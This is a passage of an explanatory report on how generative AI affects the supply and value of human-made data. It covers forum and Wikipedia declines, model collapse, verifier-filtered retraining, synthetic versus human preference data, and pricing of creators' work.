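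Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs made the best-known early estimate in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023). They compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four platforms that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. This controls for anything that affected all five platforms, such as holidays. After about six months, Stack Overflow's posts had fallen by 15.6% relative to the others, and the 2024 version of the study puts the fall at 25%. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) argue in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that the method also attributes to ChatGPT any decline caused by problems specific to Stack Overflow.

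Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found lower participation on Stack Overflow, but no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers. They suggest that people visit communities like Reddit's partly for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot doesn't provide. The timing also suggests that programmers were asking AI their questions instead of posting them on Stack Overflow. In Stack Overflow's annual surveys, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026).

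### Which questions disappeared

The loss of frontier data might be small if models could already answer the questions that people stopped posting. To study which questions had disappeared, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sampled 30 questions a day about Python programming from November 2020 to November 2025, 54,600 in all, and had a language model label each one basic, intermediate or advanced. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

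A share can rise while the number it represents falls, if the total is shrinking. The next table applies these shares to the total number of Stack Overflow questions in November 2022 and December 2025. The results are rough because the shares are for Python only and don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share in late 2025 | Questions, November 2022 | Questions, December 2025 |
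|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | 36,600 | 280 |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | 58,200 | 1,460 |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% | 16,400 | 2,240 |

On these figures, basic questions almost vanished, and advanced questions fell by about 86%. Han and colleagues use a smaller estimate of the overall decline, with questions across 30 programming languages 80% below their earlier trend. Even on that estimate, people would have asked over a quarter fewer advanced questions than expected. The mix has therefore shifted towards harder questions, as Gans predicted, but the number of hard questions has also fallen, probably in part because models now answer many of them.

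Almost all of the fall in easy questions was in subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily, such as loops and searching text for patterns. Specialised subjects, such as the data-processing tool Kafka, made up a larger share of questions than before, and programming languages with fewer past questions had smaller declines. This is the best evidence that people are asking AI instead, because models are good at answering the kinds of questions that disappeared. People boycotting the site in protest would have no reason to hold back mainly easy, common questions.

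Difficulty is an imperfect guide to what models lack, since even an easy question about new software can produce frontier data. The difficulty labels are also uncertain because four human raters all agreed on only 124 of 324 sample questions. The early losses weren't confined to poor posts. If people had stopped posting only trivial questions, the remaining posts should have earned more votes on average, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that answers, which made the site useful for training, fell by 22% after ChatGPT's release, and questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%.

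Stack Overflow rejects the idea that it is dying. In a reply quoted by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a senior executive says that 64% of respondents to the company's latest survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced questions and checking AI answers on the site. The survey, which had 30,903 responses according to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), probably missed many people who had stopped using the site, and the counts above suggest that advanced questions have become rarer. The executive is right that old answers still reach people through AI tools, but this doesn't add new answers to the site.

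Cornelißen points out that other people with the same problem can find an answer on a public forum, but not one in someone's chat with an AI. The AI company may learn from the chat, for example when a programmer reports that the suggested fix failed. Part of the supply may therefore have moved from the public web to a few companies instead of disappearing.

### Reddit and Wikipedia

Ibrahim and Zaki studied 26 Reddit communities where people ask for facts or advice, including those for legal, medical and computer problems. They compared them with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting, where a chatbot can't replace most posts. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones between the period from December 2021 to May 2022 and the same months a year later. The margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

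They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT's release and found apparent effects as large as those in earlier studies. In communities for idle curiosity, for example, posts fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after the release, but they had already been shrinking by about 18% a year. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of a few per cent, and perhaps even the 25% fall at Stack Overflow. It doesn't cast doubt on the claim that AI had sharply cut Stack Overflow's questions by 2025, when they were 87% below the trend of 2020 to 2022.

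AI-written posts could have hidden a decline in human posting, so Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI detectors on 274,411 posts. The AI-written share rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones, which is too little to hide even the smallest decline that others had reported for Reddit. Their main result covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people used it, so the result is weak evidence about 2026.

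The evidence about Wikipedia's readers is better than the evidence about its editors. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how visits to Wikipedia changed after Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. Google introduced them for all American users in May 2024 but not yet in Germany or France, so the study compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and a similar number with their French versions. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect came from Americans, their visits fell by 12% to 14%. An older estimate from the same study, 15%, still appears in other papers, including *Measuring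 Google AI Overviews* (2026).

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that after ChatGPT's release, new and popular Wikipedia articles lost more readers if they resembled its output. The evidence that people also edited less is weaker. Some readers later become editors or donors, so losing readers could eventually reduce contributions, but these studies don't test that.

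### Publishers' lost visits

Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested AI Overviews in a randomised experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They had 1,065 Americans install a Chrome extension in January 2026. For two weeks, some saw Google as usual, while the extension hid AI Overviews from others and moved the ordinary results up. The extension sent a third group to Google's conversational search, but so many of them dropped out that Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory.

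Overviews appeared in about 42% of searches. When Google showed one, people clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it. That is a fall of 38%, which Agarwal and Sen revised to 39.8% in June, according to PPC Land. Both groups searched equally often and were equally satisfied. Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* also found that people who clicked through spent about as long on the sites in both groups, so the remaining visits were no more valuable. Google's links to its sources don't make up for the loss. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 American adults and found that people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to a page with an Overview.

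Because the experiment chose at random who saw the Overviews, it is strong evidence that they reduce visits to websites. But it measured clicks, not what publishers earned or wrote afterwards, and the evidence on those later effects is weaker. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey by Digital Content Next in which publishers reported a median 10% fall in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. In April 2026 the Bauer Media Group announced that it would close its German digital subsidiary and cut 160 jobs, and gave the loss of clicks to AI Overviews as one of three reasons. Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, closed after 21 years. Such cases suggest that lost visits reduce production, though nobody has measured by how much.

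Google's AI Overviews can also help a site. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) found that comments rose by 12% in Reddit communities that Google had indexed, with no detectable change in posts. AI Overviews often link to Reddit, and visitors may stay and join in because Reddit threads offer something a short answer can't replace.

### Photographers who held back their pictures

The Unsplash study by Peukert, Staub and colleagues offers the clearest evidence that people react to AI companies using their work. In 2020 Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 photographs for training commercial AI, which included some photographers' work but not others'. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, the included photographers later uploaded about 40% fewer new pictures than the others. Over three years, the release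 made new pictures on the site about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive.

Use of AI image generators can't explain the difference, because both groups had access to them once they became widely available in 2022. It is harder to tell whether photographers were protesting or protecting their income. Professionals cut back more than casual contributors, and photographers whose work was in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training. These findings suggest they wanted to protect their earnings, but angry photographers might have done the same, and the researchers didn't ask anyone's reasons.

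The photographers didn't upload significantly more or less to Instagram, so they hadn't just moved their Unsplash pictures there. They probably hadn't lost interest in photography altogether either, since their Instagram uploads would then have fallen too. They may have kept taking pictures but withheld them from Unsplash. If so, payment or a promise not to train on their work might bring the pictures back. Neither would do much for Stack Overflow, because people with questions no longer need the site.

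### Cai's model of AI and human labour

These studies measure contributions to particular websites, while Cai's *Generative AI and Data Quality* models the whole economy. Each firm has to guess something that keeps changing, such as what customers want, and a better guess makes a better product. A firm that uses human labour pays for a person's time and acts on what that person observes. A firm that uses AI pays a set price for a system that is trained on every firm's past decisions and can explore a little on its own. Every firm's decision then becomes data for future AI.

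AI's decisions add less new information than people's, but firms don't take this into account because each one's effect on the data is tiny. When Cai simulates a large fall in the cost of AI, all firms switch to it. The data then gets worse, AI becomes less productive, and some firms return to human labour until AI does about 70% of production. In Cai's calibration, an AI decision carries 8% as much new information as a human one. If a hundred firms using human labour generated 100 units of information, they would generate 8 after all switching to AI, and about 36 after some returned to human labour.

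The recovery depends on AI producing worse data than people. If its data were much better, as in the game of Go, even a small fall in cost could lead every firm to adopt AI while the data kept improving. Where AI's data is worse, Cai recommends taxing AI use if suppliers compete, but subsidising it if there is a monopoly, which would already charge so much that too few firms used AI.

The 70% figure is no more reliable than the 8% figure it is based on. People haven't gone back to Stack Overflow, but that doesn't settle the matter, because in Cai's model they return only once AI gets worse, and AI has continued to improve.

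### When general knowledge collapses

In Cai's model, poor data eventually makes AI worse, so firms have a reason to turn back to people. The knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues lacks this correction because AI's advice to each person stays good. For example, an engineer who lets AI fix a rare bug is satisfied with the result and never writes the explanation that would have helped others.

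The model tracks the precision of a community's general knowledge, *X*, which grows as people learn and shrinks as the world changes. If *E* is what everyone's learning adds in a period and *D* is the amount of change, then

1 / *X*(next) = 1 / (*X* + *E*) + *D*.

Suppose *D* is 0.1 and *E* is 5. Knowledge, *X*, then stays at 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI advice halves *E* to 2.5 and nothing else changes, *X* falls to about 3.9 and settles there. But in the model, people need general knowledge to make use of what they learn about their own case, so the drop in *X* lowers *E* again, and *X* keeps falling with it.

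This spiral can reduce general knowledge to zero only if people cut their effort sharply when the reward for learning falls. Effort *e* costs *e*^*α*/*α*, and a permanent collapse is possible only if *α* is below 1.25, which means that a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by more than about a third. Collapse also requires either that AI advice is accurate enough or that the community already has little general knowledge. Where effort responds less, AI reduces general knowledge without destroying it. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives professions with compulsory training as an example.

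That is a demanding condition, and nobody has measured whether people meet it. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), the critique that also cites AlphaFold against the model, makes this one of its main objections. It adds that earlier technologies raised similar fears about people's minds. The declines at Stack Overflow and Wikipedia fit the model but support it only weakly, because they show people sharing and reading less in public, which people could do without learning less.

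Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate AI advice makes people better off but very accurate advice can make them worse off, so they consider limiting its accuracy. The Stone Center describes a temporary ban on AI agents while general knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap. The critique calls this politically infeasible, which seems right, since patients would get worse advice today to protect knowledge that others will need later.

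Acemoglu's team also finds that better pooling of what people learn always helps, which is a more practical goal. But *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system which pools everyone's knowledge can't reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly, while systems trained on local or specialised data can. Dai and colleagues describe a related danger, the "curse of precision", in which people rely on a good model until their own work becomes too uniform to improve it.

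### New material made with AI

People have also produced more of some kinds of data. Tens of thousands of experts now write tasks and rubrics for AI developers every week. Han and colleagues mention the gig-work company Instawork, which connects companies with people who record training footage for robots by wearing cameras on headbands while they cook, clean or water plants. This footage is new information by almost any standard, because recordings of physical work have been scarce. AI has also given people new things to ask about. For example, questions about OpenAI's programming interface became almost 19 times as common on Stack Overflow, though they made up only 0.15% of all questions there.

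Much of the other growth is AI-written text. *Generative AI and Data Quality* cites research that found a growing amount of AI-generated material on Wikipedia, often of poorer quality. Stack Overflow has opened a test version of an exchange where AI agents share solutions and check each other's.

Whether an AI-written post adds new information depends on where its content came from. An encyclopedia article that a chatbot writes from memory teaches that chatbot nothing, although another model might learn from it. If a programmer finds the cause of a bug and has a chatbot write it up, the result can be as informative as a post typed by hand. An AI agent that runs a program and records an unexpected failure also adds something new. A count of AI-written posts would treat all three cases alike, so a rise or fall in that count doesn't show how much new information people and machines are producing.

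## Whether fresh human data keeps its value

A fall in the amount people write hurts AI developers only if new human data still teaches models something they can't learn more cheaply another way. For example, developers can train on text that models write, or train again on the human data they already have.

### Model collapse

The best-known warning against training on model output comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. Then they split the articles into short passages and had the model write a continuation of each, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

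Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less accurately, fell from 115 to 34 after training on the real articles. Training on generated text raised it again by 20 to 28 points. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When models train on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences from the one before, there is a 37% chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease. After that, no later model in the chain can learn about it. Models also introduce errors, which later models learn as facts. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that data from genuine human interactions would become more valuable.

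They also found that performance fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation's training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new text on the web adds to the old text instead of replacing it, so experiments should add each generation's output to the original data. They trained small language models on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Errors rose when each new batch of stories replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when the batches accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the benefit of keeping the first dataset, whether or not people wrote it.

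They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. The next table gives the error of later generations as a multiple of the first generation's.

| Generation | Synthetic data replaces everything | Synthetic data replaces everything, but there is more of it each time | Synthetic data joins the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | About 2.9 | At most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | About 5.2 | At most 1.63 |

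When the data accumulates, generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² to the error, and these additions never total more than 1.65. In an experiment with pictures of faces, however, errors kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

The two sides disagree partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had got worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it was not collapse because the error had levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophic collapse is unrealistic, but they expect models to lose some rare material. Schaeffer and Koyejo worked on both *Position* and the Gerstgrasser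 paper, so the two papers' reassuring conclusions are not independent.

By 2026 the dispute was still open in theory. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, since an error can stay within bounds and still stop falling. But the proof assumes that nobody filters the synthetic data, and developers do. Niklaus and colleagues, for example, got better models when rewritten web pages made up half of the training mixture. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to judging collapse by averages over many chains of models, because a developer trains only one chain, and that chain can lose all its variety. This is a good reason for developers to check for lost variety, although none of them trains in a closed chain.

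Developers can also still find human text on the web. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about four fifths of the growth in pages that AI wrote or edited comes from poorly connected sites. Pages on the most central sites are the least likely to contain AI-written or AI-edited text.

Model collapse is therefore mainly a reason for developers to keep their old human data. An archive from 2020 helps to prevent collapse even if nobody writes anything new, and the large developers already have such archives. But the archive contains nothing about events since 2020, so the case for paying people to produce new data depends on what the new data contains.

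### Retraining on checked answers

Developers usually filter model output before training on it, keeping only the answers that pass a check. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own checked answers. In the paper's theory, a verifier accepts answers that are close enough to its estimate of the truth, which may be slightly wrong.

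Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 milligrams, and a model trained on only a few patient records gives answers scattered around 92. A verifier whose own estimate is 103 rejects many of the lowest answers, so the accepted ones average more than 92, and retraining on them raises the model's estimate. Suppose also that each round moves the model's estimate halfway to the verifier's.

| Round | Model starts at 92, verifier believes 100 | Model starts at 92, verifier believes 103 | Model starts at 99, verifier believes 103 |
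|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 92 | 92 | 99 |
| 1 | 96 | 97.5 | 101 |
| 2 | 98 | 100.25 | 102 |
| 3 | 99 | 101.6 | 102.5 |
| Long run | 100 | 103 | 103 |

With a correct verifier, the model keeps improving until it reaches the right dose. With a slightly wrong one, it improves quickly, comes within 0.25 of the right dose in the second round and then drifts away. A developer would do best to stop there, but would need to know the right dose to tell when that was. In the last column, the model starts out better than its verifier, so retraining only makes it worse.

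In general, each round multiplies the model's distance from the verifier's belief by at most a constant *ρ* below 1, apart from random error that disappears as the number of accepted answers grows. After *k* rounds, the distance is at most *ρ*^*k* times what it was at the start, again apart from random error. Filtering helps at first because it removes random error from a model that has seen little data, and it keeps helping as long as that gain is larger than the harm from the verifier's bias. A stricter verifier makes the model converge to the same belief faster.

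Yi and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best model scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the best verifier had also been trained on all 60,000, so the generator still needed the human-made images, which influenced it through the verifier. Weaker verifiers brought smaller gains, and some made the generator worse.

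In a second test, a small language model wrote summaries of news articles and trained on the best eighth of them. Its scores rose over several rounds and then levelled off, whereas without filtering they hardly moved. The verifier again relied on people, because it scored each summary by its overlap with a human-written one.

Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studied one that measures each answer's error exactly. If it accepts 1% of 10,000 answers, the model has only 100 answers to learn from. When a model's own mistakes are large compared with the variety in its answers, a strict verifier also tends to accept answers to questions the model already handles well, which teach it little. When developers update only some of a model's parameters, as they often do to save computing, tightening the check first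 reduced the error and then increased it. Updating all the parameters works better, and with strict enough checks, the effect of the model's initial error shrinks by a constant factor in each round.

These results help explain why training on checked output works so well in mathematics. Lean's rules are as close as anyone can get to an unbiased verifier, so repeated training leads towards correct proofs. A rubric, however, encodes what an expert believed when writing it. If a new trial shows that the right dose is 120 milligrams, a model trained with a verifier that still uses 103 will stay near 103 however long it trains. Somebody has to run the trial and update the verifier, which is a lasting reason to value new human data.

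### Human and synthetic preferences for the same money

A model can produce preference data for post-training without people by writing two answers and picking the better one. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) compared the human and model-generated data that the same budget would buy. Earlier comparisons had used equal numbers of examples, which hides the large difference in price.

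The paper estimates the price of one human judgement at $1.30, based on what crowdworkers earned for similar data in 2022. To make the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both sides of a conversation and two final answers, and a larger model voted 32 times on which answer was better.

| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human example | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Price of a synthetic example | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
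| Human examples for $1,000 | 769 | 769 |
| Synthetic examples for $1,000 | About 98,000 | About 51,500 |
| Where human data beats the best synthetic result | At $13,000, for two models of three | At no tested budget |

The researchers trained three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with budgets from $100 to $1,000, and added a $13,000 budget for human data alone. Each model answered 2,048 new requests. An AI judge compared these answers with reference answers, and a model's win rate was the share of its answers that the judge preferred.

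Synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness even fell from 88% to 79% when the synthetic data budget reached $1,000. All the synthetic examples came from one small model, so additional ones probably contained less and less that was new. The best human dataset did almost nothing at $1,000 but kept improving the models as the budget grew, and at $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, though not for Olmo.

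For summarisation, synthetic data still did better than human data. With $13,000 of human data, Llama won 59% of comparisons, against 72% for its best result with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover. After 12,000 examples, which cost $15,600, it reached 53%, still well below what synthetic data had achieved. Mixing the two sources didn't help, and most mixtures did worse than the better source alone.

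These results imply a low price for ordinary human preferences. On helpfulness, people had to judge 10,000 pairs to roughly match the quality from $400 of synthetic data, so a developer who only wanted that quality would pay about 4 cents a judgement, far below $1.30. It would pay more only if the small additional gain for Llama and Qwen was worth the extra cost.

The type of human data also mattered a great deal. One human dataset used Reddit upvotes as a measure of people's preferences, and models trained on it did worse than models with no such training. People upvote jokes and early comments as well as helpful ones, and forum comments aren't written like an assistant's answers. This result is evidence that a record of human choices isn't valuable just because it is human, though Reddit posts may still contain useful facts.

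Banerjee and colleagues compared small models, and a better generator could raise the ceiling for synthetic data. The $1.30 also pays for less than a minute of an expert's time at Mercor's average rate, so the comparison is about ordinary people's preferences rather than specialist knowledge such as a tax lawyer's. The synthetic price covers only the cost of running the models, and excludes the cost of the existing human data that trained them to write and judge.

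### Reusing scarce data

Developers can also get more out of human data by training on it repeatedly. Until recently, a common rule was that a model should be trained on the same text no more than about four times, because further repetition makes it memorise the text instead of learning from it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* raises that figure to 15 to 20, based on more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. The researchers mixed a small amount of one kind of text, such as German, with unlimited ordinary English, and the constant supply of new English delayed memorisation.

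Each repetition is worth less than the one before. If a collection has *D* words and the model sees it *r* times, the collection is worth as much as

*D* × [1 + *k*(1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*k*))]

new words, where *k* is a number that the researchers estimate from their runs. Suppose that *k* is 5. Then seeing 100 million words 15 times is worth about as much as seeing 570 million different words once, and a sixteenth pass would be worth only about 6% of the first.

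Reusing data affects the price of new data in two ways. A developer that wants the equivalent of 570 million new German words needs to buy only 100 million. But each new word is worth more because the developer will reuse it. A publisher with a rare collection could therefore charge more per word, while the next publisher with similar material may find that the developer already has enough.

In another set of the Apple runs, adding slightly worse text worked better than repeating the top 1% many more times. So developers can add decent writing instead of repeating the best text, which limits what the owners of high-quality writing can charge as long as decent writing is plentiful. More unique data still produced better models at every size tested, so reuse doesn't make new text worthless.

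Larger models may benefit less from repetition. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on several kinds of specialised text, which made up 80% of each mixture. A 520-million-parameter model did better with eight passes over a collection of mathematical writing than with 16, which took twice as much training. For court opinions, the best number of passes was 12 for this model, while the three best for an 80-million-parameter model were 16, 24 and 32. The Apple study found the same tendency. If it held for commercial models, which are far larger, developers would have to buy more new text than the 15-to-20 figure suggests. That is a long extrapolation, though, and Wang and Kanamori mention another study in which the best number of passes rose slightly with model size when the amount of training also grew.

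### Which human data models can replace

The table puts the main kinds of human data in order, from the easiest to replace to the hardest.

| Kind of data | What can replace it | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with a checker | Practice scored by a verifier | The checker and some of the problems |
| General text | Rewritten pages and reuse | Source pages |
| Expert judgement without a checker | Generated rubrics, in part | Specialist criteria and corrections |
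| People's own preferences | A model's guess at what most people want | Tastes that differ or change |
| New facts and private practice | Little so far, except measurements by machines | The facts and the practice |

The Riemann proof settles the first row for mathematics, and it is nearly settled for programming. Old worked solutions to math and programming problems will probably sell for very little. A company might still pay someone to build a checker for a field that has none.

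For general text, the strongest evidence comes from *It's All Training* (2026), by the AI company Pleias and several universities. They used models to turn 58,698 selected Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A model with about 600 million parameters, trained only on this material, beat two models of the same design by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. One of those was trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents from the web. The model also came within 5 points of a popular model of similar size that was trained on many times more text.

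A small collection of human writing was therefore very useful. But the model did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge, because its source articles left out so much. The team also had to add 130 documents about recent events, AI research and the model itself, which the Wikipedia articles couldn't cover. Models can now generate any number of explanations of how a steam engine works from a single good article, so each additional human explanation adds even less value than before.

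It is less clear whether expert judgement will keep its value. Handshake's researchers measured most of their generated rubrics against ones that experts had written. In Yi and colleagues' terms, the experts decide where the model ends up. If experts only correct a model's first draft, they spend their remaining hours on the points it gets wrong. Each of those hours could be worth more than an average hour today, but no study has measured that.

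Banerjee and colleagues' results suggest that a model can guess common preferences for about a cent. However, they told their judge to choose the answer most people would prefer. When two of the researchers rated the same 50 pairs of summaries, they agreed on only 60%. A judge that predicts the majority's choice will miss many people's tastes, and so will a model trained on its judgements. Shumailov and colleagues similarly note that the rare material that disappears first in model collapse often matters most to marginalised groups.

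People are the only source of information about what they want, so data on their preferences keeps its value. But they reveal these preferences whenever they rephrase a request to a chatbot or reject its answer, and the company that runs the chatbot gets this data without paying them.

The hardest data to replace are new facts, such as a crack in a bridge, and private, unwritten practices, such as how an insurer's staff handle an unusual claim. Practice, reuse and rewriting can't supply either. This argument rests mostly on logic, since few studies have tested it directly. But a sensor can also find the crack, and an AI agent that handles the claims will have its own record of them. As machines observe and do more, less data will have to come from people, and what remains will be mostly things they keep to themselves.

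### Checking as the scarce work

The economist Christian Catalini and co-authors argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that AI is making it ever cheaper to do any work whose results can be measured, while checking the results still takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way. They conclude that human verification becomes the scarce input, and more of the income goes to people who can tell good work from bad and take responsibility for the decision.

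Banerjee and colleagues' spending supports the first half of this. Writing all the conversations for the helpfulness data cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67, almost 99% of the total. But a model did the judging, so checking can be most of the cost without employing anyone. Lean's proof checkers are a stronger example of the same point. Catalini and co-authors' argument is most convincing where the verifier might be wrong and someone has to be held responsible for the mistake, as in medicine, law or building safety.

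They also worry about whether there will be enough people to check work. People learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, and AI is taking over junior work. Experts who write down how they judge work also help automate their own judgement, as the linguist who wrote rubrics found. If both happen, demand for human checking could rise while fewer people are left who can do it. Higher pay for senior checkers wouldn't solve this quickly, because new ones need years of practice.

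Where people keep checking AI's work, they also produce data. Suppose a pathologist reviews 1,000 AI reports on tissue samples a month and corrects 20 of them. The 980 approvals add little to a model's training, but the 20 corrections are frontier data because each identifies a mistake the model made. As the model improves, the pathologist might find only five mistakes a month, each harder to notice. The hospital would still pay for all 1,000 reviews because it needs to trust the reports, so the pathologist would keep producing corrections even if no AI developer paid for them.

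## Whether payment brings out the data that models lack

Developers have good reason to pay for new facts and corrections that models can't infer. Whether payment leads people to provide more of them depends on who sets the price and what people are paid for.

### What a single buyer pays

Suppose only one AI developer buys a translator's work, and each unit of quality is worth 1 to it. Each additional unit takes the translator more effort than the last, so to get *e* units, the developer must offer a price of *e* per unit. The efficient amount is 1, because up to that point an additional unit is worth more than the effort it takes the translator to supply it.

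The developer pays the same price for every unit, so its profit is *e* − *e*², which is highest when *e* is 0.5. At that point, more quality is worth 1 per unit but also costs the developer 1 per unit, 0.5 for the new units and 0.5 because the price of all the earlier ones rises too. The developer therefore buys half the efficient amount and pays half of what it is worth. The developer gains 0.25 and the translator gains 0.125 after the cost of the effort, which together is a quarter less than the 0.5 they would have gained at the efficient amount.

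Dai and colleagues model a market of this kind, a monopsony, to test both sides of the copyright dispute. In their model, if developers can train on everything for free, the price is zero and creators make no effort. That result is too strong, since people also write for readers, employers and their own satisfaction, but it holds for any effort that creators would make only if a developer paid them. A developer could still commission new work in advance, as buyers of expert data do, and the market would then work much as it does under strong copyright.

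Even when creators have strong individual rights, the developer sets the price, so creators put in too little effort and the AI model is less accurate than it should be. This happens even if negotiating with millions of writers costs nothing.

### The originality penalty

In Dai and colleagues' model, every question has a best answer, and each creator's work is that answer plus two kinds of error. One kind is the creator's own and shrinks with effort. The other comes from a common source, such as a fashionable but mistaken opinion, and affects some creators more than others. A historian who works from archives has almost none of this shared error, while a writer who rewords the leading textbook has a lot. The developer combines everyone's work and earns more the more accurate the result is.

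Each addition to the historian's work gives the developer new information, so the value of another unit stays constant, as it did for the translator, and the developer buys half the efficient amount. Rewordings of the textbook lose value quickly because each contains most of what the others do. In a large crowd of similar writers, doubling everyone's effort cuts the value of another unit to about a quarter, so suppose that value is 1/*e*², where *e* is effort. The efficient amount is still 1, but the developer buys about 0.79, the point where 1/*e*² equals its marginal cost of 2*e*.

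The textbook writers therefore put in 79% of the efficient effort and the historian only 50%, a gap that Dai and colleagues call the originality penalty. The historian's pay falls further short of what would bring out the efficient effort, though the historian doesn't necessarily earn a lower price than the textbook writers.

Dai and colleagues give an example with two creators, one of whom shares the common error twice as strongly as the other. The efficient plan gets 0.25 units of effort from the more original creator and none from the imitative one. Solving their equations for a developer that is the only buyer instead gives about 0.17 units from the original creator and 0.01 from the imitative one.

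The penalty is a serious problem for frontier data, because an expert with something new to teach usually has other offers and may refuse a low price. But the figure of one half assumes that the developer has no competitors. About half a dozen developers buy most expert data, so the real shortfall is probably smaller. An author who keeps the rights to a book can also license it to all of them. Mercor's contractors can sell a rubric only once, so the assumption of a single buyer fits them better than it fits publishers.

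### The curse of precision

The shortage of original work can get worse as AI improves. Suppose ordinary writers use a model to help them write. The better the model is, the more they rely on it and the more alike their mistakes become, so the next model learns less from their work. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision. Unlike ordinary model collapse, it happens even while people keep supplying new material.

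Suppose that a developer has an unlimited amount of this AI-assisted writing but no original work. In suitable units, the model's accuracy *K* settles where

*K* = 1 / (1 + *λK*),

where *λ* measures how strongly writers lean on a better model. If they don't lean on it at all, *K* is 1. If *λ* is 2, *K* is only 0.5, and if *λ* is 6, it is 0.33. No amount of additional writing of the same kind raises it further.

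In this model, a shortage of original work doesn't bring original writers back through higher prices, because the developer can't tell who is original and pays everyone the same. Suppose a given price attracts nine imitators for every original writer, and imitators' work has become almost worthless to the developer. Nine tenths of the money then goes to imitators, so the developer would lose money if it paid more than about a tenth of what original work is worth. A higher price attracts an even larger proportion of imitators, because AI lets them expand their output faster than original writers can. Original writers leave if they can earn more elsewhere.

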